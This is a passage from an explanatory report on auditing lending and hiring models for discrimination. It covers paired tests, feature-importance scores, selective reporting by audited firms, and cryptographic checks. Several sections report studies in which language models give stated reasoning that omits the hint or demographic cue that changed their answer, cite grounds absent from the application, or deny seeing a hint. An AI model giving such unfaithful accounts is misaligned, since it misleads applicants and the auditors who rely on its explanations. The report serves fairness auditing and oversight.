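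Agarwal and colleagues compared a model's reasons only where it had denied both versions of an application, and other testers should do the same. If a model denies 100 white versions and 150 minority versions, the extra 50 applicants probably have stronger finances than the rest. The average reasons would then differ even if the model explained every denial in the same way.

Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. In Georgia's Black neighbourhoods, the finance model cited credit history for 53% of minority versions and 46% of white versions, although the prompt contained no credit history. For the New York applications, Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral in 40% of minority versions and 25% of white ones, although both versions had the same loan-to-value ratio. The models' reasons also overlapped poorly with those the lenders had recorded for the same applications, so the models hadn't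 learned them from the lenders' handling of those applications. In three of the four models, the overlap was slightly worse for minority versions.

The researchers also tried adding instructions against bias. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model denied minority versions, averaged over the 15 combinations. The last column gives the number of combinations, out of 60 across the four models, in which "Other" was significantly more common for minority versions.

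| Added instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Finance version of Llama | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Excess use of "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 20 |
| Obey fair lending law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 | 35 |
| Ignore neighbourhood demographics | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 15 |
| Act as a fair lending examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 29 |

No instruction reduced the gap in every model. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore demographics halved its gap in denials. However, the model began to cite credit history more often for minority versions in 10 of the 15 combinations. An organisation that adds such an instruction should therefore retest the reasons as well as the decisions.

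The size of these gaps is weak evidence about real lending. The prompt included the percentage of minority residents, which is close to naming race, so the study doesn't show that a model would infer race from a postcode and act on it. The prompt also left out credit scores, savings and employment history, which may have given the neighbourhood more weight than it would have in a full application. The models were small and well behind those available in late 2026, and the prompts didn't follow the format used in their training, which could have weakened the effect of the added instructions. But Mistral's results still show that a model can pass a test that compares its decisions even when it would fail one that compares its reasons.

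### Whether written reasoning mentions the cue

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. This text can leave out what changed the decision, so a tester who relies on it may miss discrimination. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early demonstration from 2023. Turpin and colleagues arranged the example multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

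In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger test of this kind on twelve open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases, from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Yanda Chen and colleagues had found much lower rates in 2025, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found a rate of 75% for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit.

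The method of counting also affects the result. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the hint in 68% of cases according to one AI judge, but in 99% according to a combination of keyword rules and three other judges. A tester should therefore define what counts as a mention and have people check a sample.

By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning, on average, but only about 28.6% of the time in the answer a user sees. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A tester who can get the full reasoning should read it, because a refusal letter based on the visible answer could omit a factor stated openly in the reasoning.

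Other work suggests that the problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports misleading reasoning in response to ordinary questions, and finds that models trained to reason at length do better but still have the problem. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models denied seeing a hint that had changed their answer.

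#### Hiring tests with realistic context

Exam hints are only a rough guide to how models handle race or sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested hiring decisions directly. They began with résumés that signalled race and sex through names, and told the models not to discriminate. The gaps between groups were close to zero. Then they added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

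Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap, for example, grew from 2 to 11 points. A simple test can therefore miss a gap that appears with the employer's real prompt. Removing the phrases that praised diversity from Meta's description of its culture left the gap about the same size.

Models also reacted to a proxy for race. Karvonen and Marks removed the candidates' names and added one line about membership of a college's alumni group. Candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black, did better than those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college can also suggest prestige and region, but the gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal activity that distinguished Black from white people in a separate set of examples, so race was probably part of the explanation.

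Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' stated reasoning. The researchers also examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed when only the demographic cue changed, and again found none. Some of those decisions may have changed by chance, in which case the reasoning left nothing out, but chance can't explain the overall gap of 10 to 11 points in that test.

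Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar case in their automated search. Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. Its explanation for the rejection was the debt-to-income ratio, and its explanation for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. The model cited religion in 12.4% of the decisions that changed with religion.

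A model that mentions race more often isn't necessarily more biased. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast brought up one race-related feature in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, but Grok sometimes called such details irrelevant in loan decisions. An automatic check for mentions can also miss a model that cites a proxy, such as an activity associated with a group, without naming the group.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge the warning that tests based on mentions can overstate the problem. This dispute matters less in a discrimination test. If paired tests show that a cue the reasoning never mentions changes decisions, someone who reads only the reasoning will miss the discrimination, whether or not the reasoning counts as faithful.

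### Feature-importance scores and correlated inputs

Conventional credit models produce a score without written reasoning, so lenders often explain them with feature-importance scores. The most common kind, Shapley values, divides a prediction among the inputs. The calculation reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and measures how much each one changes the expected prediction. An input's importance is the average of the changes it produces across all the orders.

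Suppose an applicant's postcode lowers their credit score by 30 points and their income lowers it by 20, so the explanation lists postcode first. The lender then adds the applicant's school district, which always matches the postcode. The calculation gives all 30 points to whichever of the two it reveals first, so across all orders each averages 15. Income now comes first with 20, although nobody's credit score has changed. With ten such overlapping inputs, each would get only 3 points.

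*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes this effect and notes that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different results depending on whether they count the redundant input. The effect arises when the calculation uses the revealed inputs to estimate the hidden ones. Another version of the calculation fills in the hidden inputs without regard to these correlations. It gives no importance to an input that the model ignores, but if the model divides its weight between two overlapping inputs, each again looks minor. This version also tests the model on combinations that no real applicant has, such as a postcode paired with a district on the other side of the city. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) adds that a protected attribute can look less important than it is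 when a closely related input shares the credit.

A zero score for the protected attribute is weak evidence too. The bank that approves everyone from North and refuses everyone from South ignores race, so the second version would give race a score of zero. Yet the bank approves 80% of one racial group and 50% of the other. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) confirms that a zero score doesn't establish equal outcomes when inputs are correlated.

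Importance scores can badly understate the role of race even when race is one of the model's inputs. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) trained a model on real mortgage data with race among the inputs, and importance scores attributed 0.8 percentage points of the denial gap to race. A causal analysis attributed 1.9 points directly to race and another 6.1 points to race acting through debt, credit scores and other financial inputs. The importance scores had counted those indirect effects under the financial inputs. The causal figures depend on assumptions about what causes what.

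#### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated inputs can always reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. If two such inputs are about equally useful, small random differences in training decide which one the model relies on more. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In one lending experiment, 28% of the reasons for refusal changed between retrained models when the correlation between income and the debt ratio was 0.9, and none changed when it was 0.5 to 0.7.

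Caraker and colleagues conclude that auditing one model for proxies can be a coin flip. This is true when the audit is used to judge the lender's training method, but too strong when it is used to judge the model that refused a particular applicant, because retraining doesn't alter what that model relied on. They recommend training at least 25 models, averaging the scores and reporting inseparable inputs as tied, which describes the training method better than it describes any single decision.

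For a single decision, a tester can group the correlated inputs and measure their joint effect. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) does this by replacing whole blocks of an approved applicant's inputs with the refused applicant's. In the example above, postcode and school district would form a block worth 30 points. Adding their separate scores gives the same total there, but the two can differ, for example when a postcode matters more for people on low incomes.

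### Explanations that apply to only one group

An explanation can contain a proxy without mentioning the protected attribute. Sonna and Grastien detect this using background knowledge, meaning rules about which combinations of features real people can have. The method that found Yahya's gender hidden in his marital status and car loan has four steps.

1. List all the applicant's features and remove one.
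2. If someone with the remaining features could get a different decision, put it back. Repeat for every feature, which leaves a minimal explanation.
3. Add the background knowledge, here that no woman in the records is both single and seeking a car loan.
4. Check whether everyone who fits both the explanation and the background knowledge belongs to one group. If so, the explanation contains a proxy.

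A decision about an applicant can have several minimal explanations. Sonna and Grastien call the decision biased only if every one of them includes the protected attribute or a proxy for it.

Background knowledge also shows a weakness in the usual test, which changes only a person's sex and checks whether the decision changes. Changing Yahya's sex produces a single woman who wants a car loan, and the records contain no such person. Sonna and Grastien prove that, where a proxy exists, two models can make the same decisions about every real person, yet only one fails the usual test because of its decision about a person who doesn't exist.

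Finding a proxy doesn't settle whether the decision was unfair. Sonna and Grastien matched Yahya with women who had a different marital status but the same results for age, savings and loan duration. Because these women also got a good rating, Sonna and Grastien judged the decision about him fair. That conclusion depends on the two marital statuses being comparable, which a tester would have to justify.

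Real data rarely follow such exact rules, but a tester can apply the same idea more loosely by calculating what share of the people who fit a stated reason belong to the group. If women make up 40% of applicants but 90% of those who fit the reason, that reason deserves the same scrutiny as any other proxy.

### Checks on an explanation

A simple stand-in model used to explain a system can match most of its decisions and still omit the discriminatory part. A tester should therefore compare the explanation's accuracy between groups. In an invented example, a lender summarises its model as a short list of rules that correctly predicts 950 of 1,000 decisions. The rules are right for 891 of 900 applicants in group A, or 99%, but for only 59 of 100 in group B. The tester should then check whether the 41 errors in group B wrongly predict approval or refusal. If the rules predict approval in 38 cases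 that the model refused, the summary hides refusals of that group.

The tester can also change the stated reason and see whether the decision changes. Suppose the lender refuses 200 applicants from North and 200 from South, and gives high debt as the only reason each time. The tester resubmits the applications with debt at an acceptable level, and adjusts any input calculated from it. The system now approves 150 from North but only 60 from South. High debt was evidently not the whole explanation for the other 140 in South. If 100 of those are approved when the tester also changes the postcode, the lender left out a reason that mattered. When a refusal lists several reasons, the tester should correct all of them together, since any one of them might be enough for a refusal.

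Testers can run a similar check on written reasoning by deleting or altering one step and seeing whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the step probably mattered little. But Barez and colleagues explain that a model may reach the same answer another way, and that edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, which makes its response hard to interpret. Testers can avoid the second problem by changing the application instead and having the model reason again from the start. Even if the decision changes when the stated reason does, an unstated factor may also have contributed.

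Reasons can also go out of date when the lender updates its model. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, this happens more often to minority groups in credit scoring, so applicants who do what the explanation suggests may still not get a loan. A tester can resubmit corrected applications after each update and compare the approval rates.

A quicker check needs only the application files. The tester takes a sample of refusals and checks whether the files contain the information behind each stated reason. In the mortgage study, this would have shown that every mention of credit history was unfounded. The tester should then compare how often unfounded or vague reasons appear in each group.

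Testers can use importance scores, summaries and written reasoning to choose which proxies to test first, but they still need to test the live system. If an applicant qualifies under a lender's published rules but the live system refuses them, the tester should record a refusal and list the case as an error in the rules.

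## When the tested organisation controls the evidence

Auditors often can't submit applications to a live system. A lender may instead give them a file of past decisions, a copy of the model, a special interface for test queries or only a summary of its own tests. In each case the lender may have chosen the sample, the metric or the model version that the auditor sees. A good result then applies to the evidence supplied, which may not reflect how the live system treats customers.

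*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) cites two examples involving Meta: the company gave academics inconsistent data, and critics of a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm found that the algorithm had behaved differently during the study than before it. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* reports that during the 2024 European elections, researchers found large discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and what its users saw. Errors and routine updates can cause such discrepancies, so they don't prove an intention to deceive, but an auditor with only one source would have had little chance of noticing them.

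### Concealment and honest selection

Fairwashing can be deliberate, but a team can also mislead an auditor in good faith by running many reasonable tests and reporting the one with the best result. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) uses the term "discrimination hacking", or d-hacking, for such selective reporting, whether or not it is intentional. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers vary an analysis until the result is statistically significant.

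Chance alone can make the best of several test results misleading. Suppose a lender's real approval gap is 10 points, and its analysts test the model on ten random samples of 100 applicants from each group. The measured gaps will typically differ from the true gap by about 7 points, and the smallest of the ten will average close to zero.

Black and colleagues found a similar effect in mortgage records from Boston. They trained four kinds of model to approve men and women at equal rates, and repeated this with ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression did worst, with an average gap in approval rates of 20.1 points, while the other three averaged between 9.0 and 10.6. But in its most favourable division, logistic regression had a gap of 6.7 points, smaller than any other model's in that division. A lender that tried only that division would have chosen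 logistic regression as the fairest model.

Averaging over many divisions of the data doesn't help if the customers differ from the people in the data. When Black and colleagues trained and tested a logistic regression model on data from one Boston county, the gap was 8.7 points. In a more rural area nearby, the same model had a gap of 30.6 points.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) found in *One Model Many Scores* that evaluation choices alone could give the same model very different fairness scores. They recommend a multiverse analysis, which means running every reasonable combination of choices and reporting all the results. For example, if an analyst has to decide whether to count incomplete applications, withdrawn applications and repeat applicants, those three yes-or-no choices give eight combinations to report.

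An auditor can't always detect selective reporting from the published figures. Faridani (2025), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, proved that some selective reporting in research can't be detected from the distribution of the reported test statistics. The auditor therefore needs a record of every test the organisation ran, including those it didn't report.

#### Fixing the tests in advance

Black and colleagues recommend that organisations keep such a record and register their main test before running it. They also recommend reporting confidence intervals and results from several splits of the data. For language models, Zollo and colleagues also advise publishing the code and prompts. These measures are easy to adopt, but registration achieves little if the organisation has already explored the data, because it can then register a test that it knows it will pass.

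A regulator can avoid this problem by choosing the test and running the lender's model on invented applicants that the lender has never seen. The regulator has to replace those applicants regularly, because developers who test against the same hidden set many times can end up fitting their models to it.

Black and colleagues argue that an organisation claiming to be fair should have to show that its result is not just chance, as courts already expect of people who allege discrimination. Suppose a lender tests 100 applicants in each group and reports a gap of 2 percentage points. The margin of error is about 14 points, so the lender has not ruled out a gap of 16.

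### What a limited audit can guarantee

Even a perfectly honest sample says little about a model that the company can change afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much remains open. In their setting, an auditor inspects B decisions and certifies the model. The company may then deploy a different model, as long as it gives the same answers in the B inspected cases. However well the auditor chooses those cases, the company can still widen the gap in approval rates by at least

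(N − B) / s

Here, s is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap. If B is larger than N, the bound is zero.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and the audited model approves 600 from group A and 500 from group B, a gap of 0.10. Changing any of the 400 refusals in group A to an approval, or any of the 500 approvals in group B to a refusal, would widen the gap, so N is 900. After 300 inspections, the gap could still grow by (900 − 300) / 1,000 = 0.60, to 0.70. To rule out growth of more than 0.05, the auditor would have to inspect 850 decisions.

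These figures assume that the auditor inspects only decisions from the 900 that could be changed to widen the gap. A representative sample of 300 would include about 135 of them, so the other 765 could still change and the gap could grow by 0.765. Verma and colleagues prove a related result for audits whose sample must also reflect the model's actual gap. This requirement makes the certificate more informative about the audited model but leaves more room for later changes.

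The bound is a worst case, best read as a limit on what the certificate proves rather than a forecast of what companies will do. It assumes that the company can build a model with any pattern of decisions and wants the largest gap possible, even if that means approving every applicant in group A whose refusal the auditor didn't inspect, which no lender would want. When Verma and colleagues limited the company to ordinary logistic regression or a small neural network, the possible changes were much smaller. On the COMPAS reoffending data, logistic regression could change very little once the auditor had inspected about 50 cases.

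It also covers only a single audit. If an auditor later draws a random sample of live decisions, the company can't pass by matching its old answers, because it doesn't know which new cases the auditor will inspect. About 400 decisions from each group would give the auditor an 80% chance of distinguishing a gap of 0.20 from the certified 0.10. Verma and colleagues leave the theory of repeated audits to future work, but this calculation suggests that a modest sample every few months protects applicants better than one very large audit.

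#### Why clever queries may not help

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that an auditor who chooses each query based on previous answers can do no better than random sampling if the company's model can produce any pattern of decisions. One answer then reveals nothing about the next case, so only the number of people inspected in each group matters. The range of gaps between the two groups that remain possible has a width of 2 minus the sum of the shares inspected in each group.

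If the auditor inspects 150 of the 1,000 applicants in each group, the range of possible later gaps is 2 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 1.7 wide. After a representative sample, the later gap could lie between 0.865 in favour of group A and 0.835 in favour of group B. If the auditor instead inspects 150 refusals in group A and 150 approvals in group B, the range runs from 0.70 in favour of A to 1.00 in favour of B. This selection protects group B better because it lowers the largest possible gap in favour of A, but the range is just as wide.

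Simple models are easier to audit. In experiments that inspected a tenth of the data, Godinot and colleagues found that linear models left little room for change on datasets of 6,172 and 22,268 people. On a dataset of 395 students, even linear models were flexible enough to be hard to audit. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of model the company uses has to assume the most flexible kind. Asking the company helps only if the auditor can confirm the answer, which is one reason Godinot and colleagues want regulators to have more than query access.

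### Drawing and checking the sample

The simplest safeguard is for the auditor to draw the sample at random from a complete list of applications. This prevents the organisation from choosing favourable cases and takes little work if the list exists. The auditor should check that the list is complete, for instance by comparing its length with the number of applications reported in the organisation's accounts or regulatory filings.

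If the organisation insists on supplying the sample, the auditor can compare it with independent totals. Suppose public records show that 35% of a lender's applicants live in South, but only 30% of a supplied sample of 1,000 do. Random sampling would produce a difference that large only about once in 1,000 times, so the auditor has good reason to ask the lender for an explanation. A matching sample is weaker evidence, because it can match on everything the auditor compares and still be unrepresentative in other ways. The cryptography paper *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard statistical comparisons failed to detect training data that its researchers had deliberately altered.

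Choosing the cases is not enough if the organisation knows which answers the auditor will use. In a sample of 400 people, half from each group, two altered answers change the measured gap by a full point. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, propose hiding the sample:

1. The auditor and the organisation agree on a large set of cases, such as 2,000.
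2. The organisation records its model's decision in every case and can't change the record later.
3. The auditor retrieves the decisions for a secret random sample of, say, 400. A cryptographic technique called private information retrieval prevents the organisation from seeing which ones.

The auditor can also include check cases whose true answers it already knows, perhaps because real customers received them. If the organisation has altered 5% of its answers and can't recognise the check cases, 20 check cases have a 64% chance of exposing at least one alteration, and 50 have a 92% chance. If it has altered only 1%, 50 check cases have a 39% chance.

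In calculations on three datasets, hiding the sample often roughly doubled the chance of detection. These results are probably optimistic because the formula assumes that a dishonest organisation alters enough answers to be almost sure of passing, and one that accepted more risk could alter fewer. Both methods also work badly for small minorities, because a few altered answers can hide a large gap. Where the smaller group made up 8% of the data, detection remained unlikely even with 50 check cases. Sampling equal numbers from each group helps. One retrieval from an eight-gigabyte set took less than four seconds, so the computing demands are low.

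### Private knowledge and a second source

An auditor who knows what many of the right answers should look like can notice when an organisation's answers are implausible. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied auditors who collect their own labelled data, such as records of whether past applicants repaid their loans. The auditor compares the model's answers with these labels and becomes suspicious if they disagree more often than they would if the organisation were answering honestly. This works only if the data stay private, because, as they proved, an organisation that knows what the auditor expects can always give answers that appear both fair and honest. A public benchmark therefore gives no such protection.

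Even with private data, a dishonest company could hide a gap of 10 to 20 points from the auditor in experiments with census records and photographs. Using up to 5,000 cases eliminated the hidden gap only in the easiest task, recognising whether a person in a photograph was smiling. In harder tasks, honest models also make many mistakes, so the auditor has to tolerate more disagreement. Predicting who will repay a loan is probably one of the harder tasks.

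An auditor can check the evidence without knowing the right answer by comparing what the organisation's audit interface returns with what customers actually receive. The customer decisions can come from refusal letters that customers have donated or from applications that testers have submitted through the ordinary website. The two sources needn't match perfectly. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources* simulates a hiring-style audit in which the audit interface states each person's gender but the public one shows only a first name. Guessing gender from the name was right 94.2% of the time, so the auditor looks for more than the seven or so mismatches that even an honest company would produce in 127 comparisons.

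In the simulation, the company's public system had an impact ratio of 0.24, while its audit interface appeared to pass at 0.8. With 127 comparisons out of a budget of 750 queries, the auditor had a 70% chance of detecting the difference, and with about 340 the chance was practically 100%. Detecting a smaller difference would take more comparisons, and each one uses a query that could have gone towards measuring the gap. The auditor must also estimate the normal rate of mismatches from independent data, such as a census, because an organisation that supplies its own rate can set it high enough to excuse any discrepancy.

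Both sources can fail if the organisation or its model detects the test. Testers should therefore apply through ordinary accounts, where the law allows it, and at times and in numbers typical of real customers.

### Decision logs and levels of access

A decision log lets an auditor examine what happened to real applicants. For each decision, it should contain the inputs, the model version, the score, the time and any change made by an employee. The auditor can run a random sample of logged inputs through the model the organisation supplied and compare the results with the log. If the supplied model would decide 1% of cases differently from the one in use, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one such case. This comparison requires a model that gives the same answer each time, or enough repeated runs for the auditor to measure its random variation.

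The organisation writes its own logs, which are expensive to protect because they contain personal data. If it deposits a digital fingerprint of each day's log with an outside body, the auditor can detect later changes. The fingerprint can't reveal a decision that the organisation never logged, so the auditor should also check that the decisions in some customers' letters appear in the log.

An auditor with access to the model and its training data can do much more. *FairZK* (2025), a paper on cryptographic proofs, notes that almost all existing fairness tests require this access. Organisations object that it exposes trade secrets and personal data, but an auditor can work on the organisation's premises under a confidentiality agreement. The table shows what each level of access adds and what the organisation still controls.

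| The auditor has | New tests this allows | What the organisation still controls |
|---|---|---|
| A summary report | Checks of the arithmetic and the reasoning | The sample, the metric and the model version |
| An interface for test queries | Paired tests and red-team searches | Which model answers the queries |
| Decision logs | Selection rates for real applicants; replays of past decisions | Which decisions enter the log |
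| The model and its training data | Proxy searches, checks for label bias, alternative models | Whether the supplied copy is the one in use |
| Continuing access to live decisions | Detection of changes after the audit | How employees use the model's output, unless the auditor sees final decisions |

### Cryptographic proof that the audited model is in use

Cryptography can link the audited model to later decisions without revealing how the model works. Luck and colleagues explain the two main tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. To make a commitment, the organisation publishes a code that fixes its model but doesn't disclose it. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about the committed model is true without revealing anything else. During the audit, the organisation proves that this model meets the fairness standard on the test data. Afterwards, it can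 send each customer a proof that the same model produced their result.

This prevents an organisation from switching models unnoticed, as long as someone checks the proofs for individual decisions. But a model can meet the standard on the test data and fail elsewhere, particularly if the organisation knew those data in advance. In one experiment, Luck and colleagues obtained a valid proof of over 99% accuracy for a model that was less than 30% accurate on fresh cases from the same population. They judged six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable to this. The remedy is for the organisation to seal its model before the auditor draws fresh test cases.

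The proofs take considerable computing power for large models, and the organisation has to cooperate. They also cover only the calculation, so a proof can confirm that the sealed model refused an applicant, but not that the recorded income was correct or that an employee treated similar applicants alike. Secure hardware can provide a similar link between the audited model and the one in use, but the auditor then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

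### Questions to put to an audit report

A reader can ask these questions about any audit report, including one by an independent firm. A missing answer limits what the reader can conclude, but it isn't evidence of discrimination.

1. Who chose the cases, from what complete list, and which cases did they exclude?
2. Which model version did the auditor test, and what links it to the version that makes decisions today?
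3. Did the organisation know the test cases before it finished the model?
4. Who chose the metric and the threshold, and had they already seen any results?
5. How many models, samples and metrics did the organisation try, and where are the other results?
6. How large a gap could the test have missed, especially for the smallest group?
7. Who supplied the data on group membership and outcomes, and did anyone check them against another source?
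8. What did the auditor ask for and not receive?
9. Who paid for the audit, and could the organisation change the report or prevent its publication?
10. Who will sample live decisions from now on, how often, and what must the organisation do if the gap has grown?
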